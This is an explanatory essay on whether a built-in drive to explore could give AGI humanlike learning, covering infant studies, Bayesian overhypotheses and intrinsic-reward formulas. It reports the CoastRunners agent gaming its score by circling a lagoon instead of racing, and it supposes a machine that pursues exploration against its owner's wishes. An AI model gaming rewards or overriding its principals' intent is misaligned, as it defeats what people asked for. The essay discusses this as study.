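# Can a Drive to Explore Give Artificial General Intelligence Humanlike Learning?

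## What is the proposal, and what must be true for it to work?

An artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine that could learn and carry out the full range of intellectual tasks that people can. One old idea for building one is to model it on children. Children explore without anyone rewarding them for it, and they grow up with expectations that nearly everyone shares, such as that a cup pushed off a table will fall and that a person reaching for the cup probably wants it. Those expectations make later learning fast. The proposal is to give a machine a built-in drive to explore, place it in a rich environment, and let it acquire the same expectations in the same way.

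The model case is a toddler freely exploring a kitchen. The psychologist Catherine Tamis-LeMonda and colleagues filmed children in their second year at home, interfering as little as they could. According to Healio's *Active exuberant play helps infants develop cognitive social skills* (2021), the children moved among dozens of objects an hour. Half of their bouts with an object lasted 9.8 seconds or less, but together the bouts filled 60% of their time. The children spent as much time with bins, stools and cabinet doors as with toys. Researchers at NYU Steinhardt add that babies enjoy banging on pots and pans as much as playing with stuffed animals.

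By contrast, OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, describes a program rewarded only for points as it learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. The game gives points for hitting targets along the course and none for progress around it. The program found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing, so it could score without finishing the race. It circled there, catching fire and ramming other boats, and its scores averaged 20% above those of human players.

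The toddler and the program differ in what rewards them, but they also differ in body and brain, and the toddler has a parent nearby. The contrast is therefore a good reason to ask whether a drive to explore would change how a machine learns, but it is not yet evidence that such a drive would.

### Agents, rewards and world models

The boat program learned by reinforcement learning, which is training in which an agent learns, by trial, to act so as to collect more of a numerical reward. The agent is whatever chooses the actions, and everything it acts on is its environment. Barto (2012), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning*, sets out the usual scheme. At each time step the agent observes the state of the environment and picks an action, and a component called the critic returns a number, the reward signal. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy. Training adjusts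 the policy to raise the expected return, a sum of future rewards in which later ones usually count for less:

*G* = *r*₁ + γ*r*₂ + γ²*r*₃ + …

Here *r*₁ is the next reward and γ is a number between 0 and 1. When γ is 0.9, a reward that comes ten steps later counts about a third as much.

Many agents also have a world model, which predicts what will happen next given what the agent does. A toddler has something like this when she expects a cabinet door to swing as she pulls it. An agent with a good world model can simulate actions before taking them and use the same model for many different tasks.

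Barto argues that reward in reinforcement learning is a signal generated inside the animal. The "agent" corresponds to one component of the animal, the part that learns from reward, and the critic belongs inside the animal's nervous system too. When an animal gets a biscuit, the reward signal is its brain's response, not the biscuit itself. Since reward is an internal signal in every case, a designer can also compute it from the agent's own learning and use the same training methods.

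The proposal rests on the distinction between extrinsic and intrinsic reward. Extrinsic reward is for achieving a result someone has specified, such as points in a game. Intrinsic reward is calculated from the agent's own learning or experience, such as how new or surprising an observation is. A motive can be internal without being intrinsic, which the roboticists Oudeyer and Kaplan illustrate with homework in *How can we define intrinsic motivation?* A child who does homework to avoid punishment has an external, extrinsic motive. A child who does it because it will lead to a dream job has an internal motive, but it is still extrinsic because the homework serves some other end. A child who does it for fun has an intrinsic motive.

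For machines, Oudeyer and Kaplan propose a sharper test, under which a reward is intrinsic only if calculating it doesn't depend on what the signals mean. A program can calculate how surprising a stream of numbers is without knowing whether they stand for temperature or colour, but it can't calculate hunger without knowing what the numbers represent. By this test, a robot's reward for a full battery is internal but not intrinsic. Exploration appeals to engineers largely because a reward that doesn't depend on meaning could in principle be used in any body in any world. An exploration drive, then, is a built-in intrinsic reward that leads an agent to seek varied, new or informative experience.

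### What "humanlike learning" means

Suppose a learner has watched two red ceramic mugs fall on a kitchen floor and break, and two blue plastic bowls fall and bounce. "Red things break" and "ceramic things break" both fit what the learner has seen. Now a red plastic cup rolls off the counter. The first rule predicts that it will break and the second that it will bounce, and the learner can't tell from the four earlier falls which is right.

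An inductive bias is whatever makes a learner prefer one generalisation over others that fit the same data equally well. Probability theory shows exactly where it enters. Call the data *D* and the two rules *h*₁ and *h*₂. Bayes' rule gives the odds between them once the data are in:

P(*h*₁ | *D*) / P(*h*₂ | *D*) = [P(*D* | *h*₁) / P(*D* | *h*₂)] × [P(*h*₁) / P(*h*₂)]

Both rules fit the data equally well, so the first fraction on the right is 1 and the data leave the learner's starting odds unchanged. Most people would bet on the bounce, but they did not learn to do so from the four falls. A neural network has no list of starting odds, but its architecture, training method and earlier learning still bias its predictions. A learner with no bias could only memorise, and would have no grounds for any prediction about the red cup.

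Everyday biases are the inductive biases nearly all people share about objects, causes, words and other people. They are a large part of why people need so few examples to learn. *Using Natural Language and Program Abstractions to Instill Human Inductive Biases* (2022) says that strong biases towards abstract structure let humans generalise to new environments without much experience. It treats putting such biases into machines as a step towards general intelligence.

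"Humanlike learning" here refers to how a machine generalises and how fast it learns, not to how capable it is or what it values. A chess engine can beat every grandmaster without learning the way a person does, while a three-year-old who can't play chess still learns in a humanlike way. Values are separate too, since a locksmith and a burglar have the same expectations about locks but different aims.

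### A chain of four links

Versions of the proposal have circulated for years. BOLD's *What AI researchers can learn from children’s learning* names curiosity and a drive to control one's surroundings as possible keys to general-purpose AI that learns without explicit rewards. *Unsupervised Learning of Goal Spaces for Intrinsically Motivated Goal Exploration* (2018) calls childlike exploration an essential dimension of artificial intelligence. The benefit BOLD points to is that agents with such drives learn faster and solve a broader range of problems. Humanlike generalisation is a more demanding target, and a drive to explore would reach it only if four things were all true:

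1. The drive can be specified, as a calculation the machine can run on its own experience.
2. The drive produces exploration that is rich and that keeps going.
3. That exploration yields the right experience, with enough in it about objects, causes and people.
4. That experience produces everyday biases in this particular learner.

Psychologists do not agree on what drives a child to explore, which makes the drive harder to specify. *Curiosity-driven exploration* (Modirshanechi, Kondrakiewicz and colleagues) describes curiosity as a desire to explore the unknown even when there is no apparent reason to. But *The psychology and neuroscience of curiosity* (Kidd and Hayden, 2015) points out that the field has no accepted definition, and that an observer often cannot tell curiosity from similar motives. A monkey that works for a look out of a window may be curious, or it may expect to see something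 useful. An engineer therefore has no finished design to copy and has to choose among many candidate formulas. *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (Keller, Kutscher and colleagues, 2026) compared 24 of them. The alignment researchers Steven Byrnes and Jacob Cannell also disagree over whether one general drive could replace many specific ones.

A precisely specified drive can still produce poor exploration. Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner (2007), in *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development*, imagine a robot that seeks whatever it predicts worst. Such a robot might discover that it bounces unpredictably when it runs fast into a wall, and then keep running into the wall.

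Wide exploration may also miss what matters. A machine that visited every corner of a world without people in it would learn nothing about people. In experiments by Keller and colleagues, each drive could affect an agent's world model only through the experience it collected. They then tested how well the agent could do a task using that model, before it had practised the task. When agents controlled simulated bodies and received direct readings of the bodies' states, many of the drives produced agents that matched those trained on the task. In Craftax, a survival game of gathering and crafting in which the agents saw only images, the best drive reached 51% of the task-trained score. Several drives that had beaten random exploration with the simulated bodies no longer did so in the game. So whether a drive gathers useful experience depends heavily on the agent's environment. The tests also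 measured control, and an agent can be good at control while generalising in ways no person would.

The last link, from experience to what is learned, is the easiest to overlook. Learners can draw different lessons from the same experience, as the red cup shows. Two machines with different architectures and training methods could spend the same year in the same kitchen and form different expectations. Children learn with a human brain, so even someone who had established everything about the drive, the exploration and the experience might still not know whether a neural network would end up expecting what a child expects.

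The proposal works only if all four conditions hold, so a reader could be fairly confident in each and still doubt the whole. If each condition had an 80% chance of holding, given that the earlier ones held, the chance of all four holding would be about 41%. If any condition failed, this route to humanlike learning would be ruled out, but others would remain open, such as training on what humans have written.

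### Where the idea came from

In the 1940s, the leading theory of motivation was the psychologist Clark Hull's, which held that all behaviour served bodily needs such as hunger, either directly or through learned association. Animal experiments repeatedly contradicted it. Rats crossed electrified grids to reach unfamiliar spaces, and Harry Harlow's rhesus monkeys worked for hours at mechanical puzzles without being offered food. Barto gives two reasons why most psychologists rejected the explanation that exploring had become rewarding because it had so often led to food. Children explore very soon after birth, before they could have learned to associate exploring with food. A learned reward also loses its force unless the original reward keeps following it, but the chance to explore keeps motivating animals even when no such reward follows.

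From the 1950s on, Daniel Berlyne did more than anyone to work out what triggers curiosity. He separated perceptual curiosity, the attraction to new sights or sounds, from epistemic curiosity, the desire for knowledge, which he thought was mainly human. The triggers he listed included novelty, surprise, incongruity and complexity. All of them depend on comparing one piece of information with another, and Berlyne noted that information theory could describe them all. Animals and people seemed to find a moderate degree of novelty most rewarding. Engineers could build on this work because a computer can compare what an agent expected with what it observed.

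Jürgen Schmidhuber turned that calculation into a reward. His first version, from 1990, rewarded an agent whenever its world model predicted wrongly. As the model improved, the reward shrank and the agent moved on, much as if bored. But where events are inherently unpredictable, the errors never shrink, so the agent keeps collecting reward without learning anything. Schmidhuber (1991), in *Curious Model-Building Control Systems*, therefore added a module that estimated how reliable the world model's predictions were, and tied the reward to changes in that estimate. In a partly random artificial world of 100 states, the model's error fell up to ten times faster than under random search. Random search is a weak baseline and 100 states is a tiny world, but the principle of rewarding improvement instead of error has lasted. *Curiosity and Metacognition* (2026) still describes intrinsic rewards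 as proportional to the fall in prediction errors.

Oudeyer and colleagues applied the principle to a robot. They put an AIBO, Sony's robot dog, on a baby's play mat with one toy it could bite and another it could knock, and rewarded it for learning progress, the rate at which its predictions were improving. In the run they describe most fully, the robot first moved at random, then spent a while just turning its head. Next it bit in every direction, then bashed in every direction, and later aimed its bites and bashes at the right toys, an order nobody had programmed. Of 200 simulated runs, 34% went through the whole progression from looking to misdirected biting and bashing, and then to well-aimed biting and bashing. Every run reached a period of regular successful biting, and 78% reached one of successful bashing. This was the first good sign that a single drive might produce something like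 developmental stages. But the designers had given the robot a good deal of help: its movements were ready-made, visual tags marked the toys, and everything on the mat came back to rest before its next move.

By 2026 machines could explore without an intrinsic reward. In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) left thirteen AI agents on a simulated island for thirty hours each, with no task. The agents climbed hills, stacked blocks and ran experiments on the island's physics. Afterwards they generally beat inexperienced agents at set goals such as building a tall tower. But their curiosity came from a text file that described them as curious and easily bored, and the language model behind them had already learned from vast amounts of human writing. The experiment demonstrates self-directed learning, but it provides little evidence about whether a drive to explore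 could teach everyday biases to a machine that began without them.

### Why alignment researchers care

Alignment research tries to make AI systems do what people intend. Its interest in humanlike learning stems from the problem with the boat. Human players knew without being told that the aim of a race is to finish, and the designers had relied on that knowledge without noticing. OpenAI suggested, as one remedy, training a program on many similar games so that it could infer a "common sense" reward for a new one, closer to how a person would approach it. A machine with everyday biases might infer unstated goals in a much wider range of situations. Someone who asks a guest to clear the table does not have to add that the plates should not be broken, and nobody could list every such condition in advance.

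The same biases might make a machine easier to predict. People predict one another's behaviour in new situations largely by assuming that others will see those situations as they do. If a machine generalises very differently from people, its good conduct in a thousand tests may be weak evidence of how it will behave in the next case, since many different rules could have produced that conduct. OpenAI gave the example of a program trained on racing games in which leaving the road has minor consequences. The program might wrongly conclude that leaving the road also matters little when the stakes are higher.

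A machine that is easier to instruct won't necessarily obey, and a drive to explore might bring its own hazards. The machine could understand exactly what its owner meant by "clear the table" and still keep opening cabinets to explore them.

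## What are the everyday biases of human learners, and can they be learned?

A drive to explore can give a machine only what experience can teach. The proposal therefore depends on which expectations people share and how children acquire them. If children are born with some of these expectations, a machine that explores exactly as a child does could still lack them. Psychologists have found ways to look for some of them in infants only a few months old.

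### Objects persist and are solid

For decades the standard account of what infants know about objects came from the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget. He observed that before about nine months, infants who watch a cloth cover a toy don't lift the cloth to get the toy back, although they can lift cloths and grasp toys. He concluded that for a young infant, an object stops existing when it goes out of sight. In *Object permanence in five-month-old infants*, Baillargeon, Spelke and Wasserman (1985) thought infants might instead fail because the search task requires them to perform one action to make another possible, so they designed a test that required only looking.

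Baillargeon and colleagues showed 21 infants a screen swinging back and forth through 180 degrees, like a drawbridge, until the infants looked at it about half as long as at first. Then they stood a yellow box behind the screen, where the rising screen would hide it. In one test event the screen stopped at 120 degrees, when it reached the box. In the other it swung through the full 180 degrees, then swung back to reveal the box intact. An infant who lost track of the box should have preferred the shorter swing, because it was new. Instead the infants looked longer at the full swing, which is impossible if the box is still there. In a control experiment with 22 other infants, the box stood out of the screen's way, and the infants showed no overall preference. The researchers concluded that five-month-olds expect hidden objects to persist and expect solid objects not to pass through one another.

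Looking time is indirect evidence, though, and some researchers have disputed the conclusion. Bogartz, Shinskey and Schilling (2000), in *Object Permanence in Five-and-a-Half-Month-Old Infants?*, varied which of three screen events each of 36 infants first got used to. They could explain the looking times by infants' preferences for new and familiar displays, without assuming any beliefs about the box. Older children also make mistakes that seem strange if they understood solidity as infants. Hood, Carey and Prasada (2000), in *Predicting the Outcomes of Physical Events*, gave 153 two-year-olds search tasks adapted from the looking experiments. After a hidden shelf had blocked a ball's fall, the children failed to look for the ball in the right place. Infants may have an expectation that they can't yet use to guide a search, or researchers may have read too much into the looking times.

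The drawbridge experiment is one of many that suggest infants know about objects early. The psychologist Elizabeth Spelke, who helped design it, reviews decades of this work in *Précis of What Babies Know* (2024). In one experiment, Philip Kellman and Spelke showed four-month-olds a rod with its middle hidden. When the two visible ends moved together, the infants treated them as parts of one object. When the rod stayed still, they seemed to have no expectation either way. In another, Fei Xu and Susan Carey let ten-month-olds watch a toy duck and a shoe appear in turn from behind a single screen. When the screen came away, the infants were no more surprised to find one object than two. Infants seem to track objects by how they move through space, but at ten months they still don't use appearance to count them, so humanlike expectations about objects include gaps.

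### New nouns name things of the same shape

A toddler who hears "cup" for the first time could take the word to mean the handle, the colour or anything made of china. By about their second birthday, children tend to guess that a new word applies to other things of the same shape. Psychologists call this the shape bias, and researchers now test neural networks for it too. But preschoolers often extend a name to things with the same function when they can see what an object is for.

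The shape bias is also the one for which there is direct evidence of learning. In *Object Name Learning Provides On-the-Job Training for Attention*, Smith, Jones and colleagues (2002) taught it early to 17-month-olds, who don't yet systematically extend names to new objects by shape. Eight children came to the laboratory to play once a week for seven weeks. They learned four made-up names, such as "zup", each for two objects of the same shape but different size, colour and texture. In each session an adult played with each pair of objects for five minutes and named each object at least ten times. Another eight children had no training.

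The trained children extended the names they knew to new objects by shape 88% of the time, compared with 36% for the untrained children. A child choosing at random among the three objects would score 33%. The more telling test used names and objects that were new to all the children. The trained children still chose by shape 70% of the time, compared with 34% for the untrained children. Outside the laboratory, the trained children learned an average of 41.4 new object names over eight weeks, while the others learned 13.8. The two groups did not differ in how many other words they learned.

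Each group had eight children and the vocabulary counts came from parents, so the training might have just encouraged some parents to name more things at home. Smith and colleagues tested this with 24 more children in three groups, all of which came in weekly. The first group repeated the original training and, when they heard a new name, chose objects by shape 65% of the time. The second learned names for pairs that matched in colour or texture, and chose by shape 34% of the time. The third played with the original same-shape pairs without hearing names for them, and chose by shape 32% of the time. Vocabulary growth sped up only in the first group.

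So experience with only four categories can teach an everyday bias. But an adult chose, paired and named the objects, so these children did not find the bias by exploring on their own. The children who heard no names learned that shape mattered for those particular objects, but they did not come to expect new names to follow shape. A machine left to explore objects alone would be closer to that third group.

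### People act for goals

When someone reaches past a ball to pick up a toy bear, an adult sees a person who wants the bear. Infants, too, evidently register what a person is reaching for, and not only how her arm moves. *Infants rationally infer the goals of other people's reaches* (Woo, 2023) describes a classic experiment by Amanda Woodward (1998) in which infants of six and nine months watched a person reach for one of two objects. Then the objects swapped places. The infants looked longer when the person reached to the old place for a different object than when she reached to a new place for the original one, which suggests that a change of object struck them more than a change of path.

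Practice seems to help, since infants with some experience of reaching show this pattern as early as three months. That fits the idea that children learn about other people's goals by pursuing their own. But Woo reports that infants can also infer the goals of reaches they can't yet perform, so their own practice can't be the whole explanation.

### Causes follow general patterns

A person who has seen a cup shatter doesn't need to drop a bowl to know what would happen. Lange and Kording (2025) point out in *Causality in the human niche* that everyday objects come in similar types with similar causal properties, and that people readily apply what they know about one type to another. People also have expectations about what kinds of cause to look for. Lecture slides from the University of Edinburgh give the example that causes act without contact more often in some domains than in others.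 Someone who wants to know why a ball started rolling looks for whatever hit it, but has no reason to look for a collision when a lamp comes on or a child leaves the room.

An expectation of this sort is an overhypothesis, a learned expectation about what kind of pattern will appear in new cases. For example, "this switch works that lamp" is a hypothesis about one switch, while "switches work things at a distance" is an overhypothesis that narrows the possibilities for every switch a person meets. Some causal expectations appear early. Baillargeon and colleagues cite experiments by Alan Leslie suggesting that young infants expect an object to start moving only when another object touches it.

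Exploration is also most useful for learning about causes. Lange and Kording give the example of students who spend the least time on their problem sets and get the highest grades. A researcher couldn't tell from more students' records whether working less would raise anyone's grade, because able students may finish sooner, but could find out by changing how long students worked and observing the results. A toddler flipping a switch and a machine exploring its surroundings are both running this kind of experiment.

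### What these expectations are worth

Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, measured how much adults rely on such expectations by taking them away. They built a simple game in which a figure must climb ladders, avoid enemies and spikes, fetch a key and reach a door. Then they redrew it in several ways, leaving the layout and the shortest route unchanged. A separate group of 120 people played each version. The players knew the controls and that they should finish quickly, but nobody told them the goal.

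| What was different | Average minutes to finish | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original game) | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Ladders needed an unusual sequence of key presses | 3.6 | 6 |
| Plain blocks replaced the pictures of objects | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Empty space looked like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Pictures were misleading, such as coins for enemies | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Empty space looked solid, and no two platforms or ladders looked alike | 7.6 | 14.8 |
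| Dummy blocks hid where the objects were | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| All the visual cues about objects were missing | 20 | 40 |

It clearly helped players to know what a key or a spike is. In the original game, nearly everyone fetched the key before going to the door, but when both were plain blocks, only 42 of the 120 players reached the key first. More general expectations helped even more, since players lost the most time when they could no longer tell where the objects were or assume that things that look alike behave alike. With every visual cue gone, they wandered almost at random. So many players gave up on this version that Dubey and colleagues had to raise the pay from $1 to $2.25, and the 20-minute average may understate how hard it was.

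The researchers also tested an agent with a curiosity reward on a smaller game. Forty adults had finished that game in just under a minute, using about 3,000 inputs. The agent needed about 4 million, while a standard agent without the reward came nowhere near finishing even after 10 million steps. Redrawing the objects, hiding them or disguising the empty space made no significant difference to the curious agent, which had no prior expectations about them. But when similar things no longer looked alike, it took nearly twice as long. Dubey and colleagues attribute this to its convolutional neural network, which applies the same pattern detectors all over an image and so treats things that look alike in the same way, the only humanlike bias the agent had.

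This result is less damaging to the exploration proposal than it may look. The agent started from nothing on a single small game, whereas the adults had spent decades exploring the world and many had surely played other games. A fair test would let the agent explore widely first. The adults also knew things no infant could, such as the convention that spikes kill. But Dubey and colleagues note that the cues whose loss hurt performance most correspond to what infants acquire earliest. Infants have a primitive notion of objects by about two months and begin grouping things by similarity at three to five months, but they don't recognize individual objects quickly and accurately until nearer two years. That ordering comes from one game, but it suggests that the earliest and most general expectations are most worth giving to a machine.

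### Born with it, or learned?

Spelke argues that infants start with at least six systems of "core knowledge", which deal with places, objects, agents, social beings, number and geometry. These systems work automatically and unconsciously from birth and continue into adulthood. The best evidence comes from creatures with almost no experience. Newborn infants and newly hatched chicks can perceive a partly hidden moving object as complete. Newborns who hear a sequence of syllables look longer at a display with a matching number of objects when the numbers differ as much as 4 and 12, but not when they are 4 and 8.

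The cognitive scientists Tomer Ullman and Joshua Tenenbaum have proposed that the object system might work like a physics engine, the part of a video game that calculates where everything will be a moment later. An infant with something similar could run it forwards to predict where a hidden ball will come out, or work backwards from a collision to infer that a box is solid. Spelke guesses that the engine comes from neural activity before birth, which might simulate solid objects moving and colliding. In mice that cannot yet see, activity in the visual system already simulates the flow of images they will see when they move.

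Steven Byrnes defends nearly the opposite view of the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, in *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*. He thinks the cortex learns from scratch, like a neural network that starts with random settings, and that evolution did not "pretrain" it with useful knowledge. In his self-described "caricatured" summary of the debate, the computational neuroscientist Randall O'Reilly shares his view, while Tenenbaum and evolutionary psychologists such as Steven Pinker think that evolution equipped the mind with specialised modules. Byrnes agrees that evolution built a great deal into the brain, but he places it in the hypothalamus and brainstem. Much of it takes the form of innate drives, which determine what a child wants rather than what she believes.

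The newborn evidence is less of a problem for Byrnes than it first appears. Newborns saw the half-hidden rod as complete only when it moved in rapid jumps. Spelke takes this as a sign that the superior colliculus, which is in the brainstem rather than the cortex, was responsible. A newborn could therefore have inborn expectations about moving objects even if the cortex started blank. The two camps would still disagree about how much of a one-year-old's knowledge was inborn, and looking times alone can't settle that.

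Moore and Lewkowicz (2024), in *How do babies come to know what babies know?*, also object to Spelke's account, arguing that calling core knowledge a product of evolution leaves out how it develops in each child. Margolis and Laurence (2024), in *Concepts, Core Knowledge, and the Rationalism-Empiricism Debate*, think that its six inborn systems are too few. Moore and Lewkowicz's objection matters more to an engineer, because knowing that a system is innate isn't enough to build it.

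If Spelke is right, an exploring machine begins well behind a newborn, and its designers must either build in something like core knowledge or give the machine enough experience to learn it. Learning it might be possible, since a machine could still learn an expectation that humans got from evolution. If Byrnes is right, a general learning method can reach adult common sense from a blank cortex. That is encouraging, but only for a machine that learns similarly enough and has suitable drives.

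### How a bias can be learned from marbles

A learner can acquire a bias from experience, even though learning anything from experience already takes a bias. *Learning overhypotheses with hierarchical Bayesian models* (Kemp, Perfors and Tenenbaum, 2007) shows how this can work, starting from an example by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Someone empties several bags of marbles from a stack and finds that some hold only black marbles and others only white. She then draws one black marble from a new bag. One marble is normally weak evidence about what else is in a bag, but she can be fairly sure that the rest are black, because she has learned from the earlier bags that the marbles in each bag tend to be the same color.

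In the model, each bag has its own proportion of black marbles, and two numbers describe the whole stack. The base rate is the overall share of black, here fixed at 0.5. The concentration, *a*, controls how mixed the individual bags are. Nearly every bag is close to a single colour when *a* is small, and close to half and half when *a* is large. The learner has to infer *a*, and what it infers is the overhypothesis.

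Suppose the first marble from a new bag is black. The chance that the second is black too is

P(second black | first black) = (0.5*a* + 1) / (*a* + 1)

The formula treats *a* as a number of imaginary marbles, half of them black, that the learner has already drawn from the bag. The real black marble adds one to both the black count and the total. If *a* is 0.1, the imaginary marbles have little effect, and the chance of a match is 1.05/1.1, or about 0.95. If *a* is 10, they far outnumber the real one, and the chance is 6/11, or about 0.55.

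Now suppose the learner thinks these two values of *a* equally likely and draws five marbles from a bag, all of them black. The chance of that is the product of the chances of each draw given the ones before it:

0.5 × (0.5*a* + 1)/(*a* + 1) × (0.5*a* + 2)/(*a* + 2) × (0.5*a* + 3)/(*a* + 3) × (0.5*a* + 4)/(*a* + 4)

This comes to about 0.453 if *a* is 0.1 and 0.063 if *a* is 10, so the bag is evidence for the smaller value by about 7 to 1. An all-white bag gives the same ratio, and three bags of either kind together give about 370 to 1. Before opening any bags, the learner would have given a 75% chance that the second marble from a bag would match the first. After three bags, it gives about 95% for a new bag.

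But if the learner takes only one marble from each bag, it learns nothing about *a*, even after a thousand bags, because the chance that a first marble is black is 0.5 whatever *a* is. A second marble from the same bag does provide evidence. A matching pair favours *a* = 0.1 by 1.75 to 1, and a mismatched pair favours *a* = 10 by 10 to 1. In Kemp and colleagues' simulations, which allowed a whole range of values for *a* and also had to infer the base rate, a learner with 64 draws did best by taking two marbles from each of 32 bags. When it took 32 from each of two bags, it learned a lot about those two bags and much less about bags in general.

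So whether a learner can acquire the bias depends on how it samples, which a drive to explore would affect. An agent rewarded only for opening new bags might take one marble from each, and then it would not discover that bags are uniform, however many it opened. An agent that kept drawing from one bag would do little better. The toddlers who moved between dozens of household objects an hour may have been sampling usefully, if the house held more than one of each kind of thing and they could tell which things belonged together.

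The model also accounts for much of what Smith and colleagues found. Their training used four categories with two objects in each, and when Kemp and colleagues gave the model the same examples, it too extended new names by shape. Another version also had to infer how many broad kinds of thing there were, and four categories were enough for it to learn that names for solid objects go with shape and names for substances go with material. But the model also predicts that the children who heard no names should have learned the bias if they knew which objects belonged together, and they didn't learn it. Kemp and colleagues suggest that without names the children may not have realised that the objects in each pair were the same kind of thing. Alternatively, names may play a special role that the model leaves out.

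Kemp and colleagues also point out that a learner can become sure of a general pattern while still unsure about every particular case. When most pairs drawn from 32 bags were mixed, their model gave a high probability that bags in general were mixed, but its estimates of what was in any one bag remained very uncertain. A child might likewise learn that objects are solid and hold together before she knows much about any single object, and an expectation that appears so early could easily be mistaken for an inborn one. This is a plausible alternative to core knowledge for a five-month-old, but it is harder to apply to a newly hatched chick, which has had little chance to learn.

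### What "no free lunch" does and doesn't rule out

Kemp and colleagues told the marble learner what counted as a colour and which marble came from which bag, and they gave it starting odds for *a*. They accept that any such model needs some initial knowledge at the top. The reason is the "no free lunch" theorems. *Minimally Naturalistic Artificial Intelligence* (Hansen, 2017) gives a broad reading of these theorems, on which no inductive bias is best in every possible world and learning without any bias is impossible.

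Suppose, for example, that a learner has watched any number of objects fall, and three new ones are about to fall off a counter. Each will either break or bounce, so there are eight possible outcomes. If all eight are equally likely whatever happened before, any set of predictions will be right about 1.5 of the three objects on average, because the prediction for each object matches four of the eight outcomes. A careful scientist would do no better on average than someone who tossed a coin or someone who always predicted the opposite of what the scientist did.

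Exploring more shows the learner more falls, but the argument is about the falls it hasn't seen. So even an ideal drive to explore can't produce humanlike learning unless the learner already has some inductive bias.

The theorem does not rule out a machine that learns most of its biases. It treats all possible worlds as equally likely, but ours is much more orderly than most of them. Ceramic mugs break as easily today as they did yesterday. As Hansen remarks, how badly an agent would do in a fictional universe is irrelevant. The starting bias does not have to be detailed either. In the marble model it was a mild preference about one number, and the curious game-player managed with an architecture that treated similar-looking things alike. The theorem does not settle whether a modest starting bias and a great deal of experience would lead a machine to the same expectations as people.

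Hansen thinks that whether an agent can learn humanlike biases depends on how closely its training environment resembles the human one, since even a rich environment can teach the wrong biases. He imagines an agent that learns to follow driving directions from a simulated teacher who sometimes assumes that parallel streets meet. A good learner there would keep checking which geometry the teacher had in mind, a habit that would waste time on real roads. The same problem recurs if the agent learns how to learn, because it would then pick up the simulation's patterns of variation instead of the real world's.

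Humanlike biases have an extra advantage in the real world. Lange and Kording observe that people designed much of their environment to suit people, so a learner that shares their expectations can guess roughly how door handles and light switches work. Those expectations become a handicap when a designer violates them. In one of Dubey and colleagues' games, 30 people assumed that the goal was to reach a princess on the screen and went straight to her, which ended the game. They missed rewards hidden in the empty space around her, and an agent that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward.

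## How can a drive to explore be written as a reward?

The learner with the bags of marbles had to draw a second marble from some of the bags to find out that each bag was uniform. The formula for a machine's intrinsic reward helps determine whether it would draw that second marble. Researchers have proposed many formulas, and two that both sound like curiosity can lead the same agent to spend its time on different things in the same room.

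As an example, suppose an agent is in a room with four things. The first is a blank wall. The second is a machine that shows a new flip of a fair coin every second, and the agent already knows that the coin is fair. The third is a sealed box containing a ball that is equally likely to be red or blue. The fourth is a light switch that the agent has used often enough to know exactly what it does. Most of the formulas give an amount in bits, where one bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely.

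### Counting visits

The simplest formula rewards an agent for going where it has seldom been. If *N*(*s*) is how many times the agent has been in state *s*, counting the present visit, the reward is

*r* = 1/√*N*(*s*)

A state is a description of the agent's situation, such as which object it is looking at. The first look at any object earns a reward of 1, the second about 0.71 and the hundredth 0.1. The agent seeks whatever it has seen least, so it would divide its time evenly among the four objects and earn as much from the wall as from the box.

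In a small world the agent needs only a table of counts. But a robot with a camera almost never receives the same image twice, so every count would stay at 1 and everything would seem new. *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (2016) gets round this with a "pseudo-count", which comes from a model that estimates how probable each image is. Suppose the model gives an image probability ρ, and would give it ρ′ after seeing it once more. The pseudo-count *N̂* and the pseudo-total *n̂* are the numbers that make this change look like ordinary counting:

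ρ = *N̂*/*n̂* and ρ′ = (*N̂* + 1)/(*n̂* + 1)

If the probability rises from 1/4 to 2/5, the pseudo-count is 1 out of 4. If it rises only from 100/400 to 101/401, the pseudo-count is 100, and the image counts as familiar. An image the agent has never seen can have a high count if it resembles many that the agent has seen. The agent now needs a good model of images, and its sense of novelty depends on which images that model treats as similar.

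### Surprise

Surprisal is how improbable an observation was under the agent's predictions. If *p*(*o*) is the probability that the world model gave to the next observation *o*, the reward is

*r* = −log₂ *p*(*o*)

The agent predicts the wall with certainty, so looking at it earns −log₂ 1, or 0 bits. Each coin flip result has a probability of ½, so the agent earns 1 bit every second for as long as it watches. Opening the box also earns 1 bit, but a second look earns nothing because the agent now knows the colour. The switch does what the agent predicts, so using it earns 0 bits.

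Surprisal takes little computation because it needs only a prediction and the outcome. Many programs use the squared difference between the two, which amounts to the same thing if the model treats its errors as bell-shaped noise of a fixed size. Schmidhuber's first curious agent, from 1990, worked in roughly this way. The method does well in worlds without randomness. Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues call it "simple but surprisingly effective" in *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* (2026). In the room, though, an agent that maximized surprisal would open the box and then watch coin flips forever.

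### Information gain

A reward that ignores the coin has to distinguish between being surprised and learning something. Let θ stand for whatever is fixed about the world but unknown to the agent, such as the colour of the ball. Information gain compares the agent's beliefs about θ before and after an observation:

*r* = Σ *p*(θ | *o*) log₂ [*p*(θ | *o*) / *p*(θ)]

The sum runs over all possible values of θ. Before the agent opens the box, red and blue each have a probability of ½. Afterwards one of them has a probability of 1, so the reward is log₂(1/½), or 1 bit. A coin flip gives no reward, because the agent already knew the coin was fair and no flip changes its beliefs about the machine. The agent has nothing to learn from the wall or the switch either. An agent with this reward would open the box and then have no reason to do anything else in the room.

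The two rewards are closely related. Bayes' rule says that *p*(*o* | θ)/*p*(*o*) equals *p*(θ | *o*)/*p*(θ). Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

−log₂ *p*(*o*) = log₂ [*p*(θ | *o*) / *p*(θ)] − log₂ *p*(*o* | θ)

The left side is surprisal. Now average both sides over what θ might be and what the agent might observe. The first term on the right becomes the expected information gain. The second becomes the surprise that would remain for someone who already knew θ, which no amount of learning can remove. So

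expected surprisal = expected information gain + irreducible randomness

For the box, this is 1 = 1 + 0. For the coin machine, it is 1 = 0 + 1.

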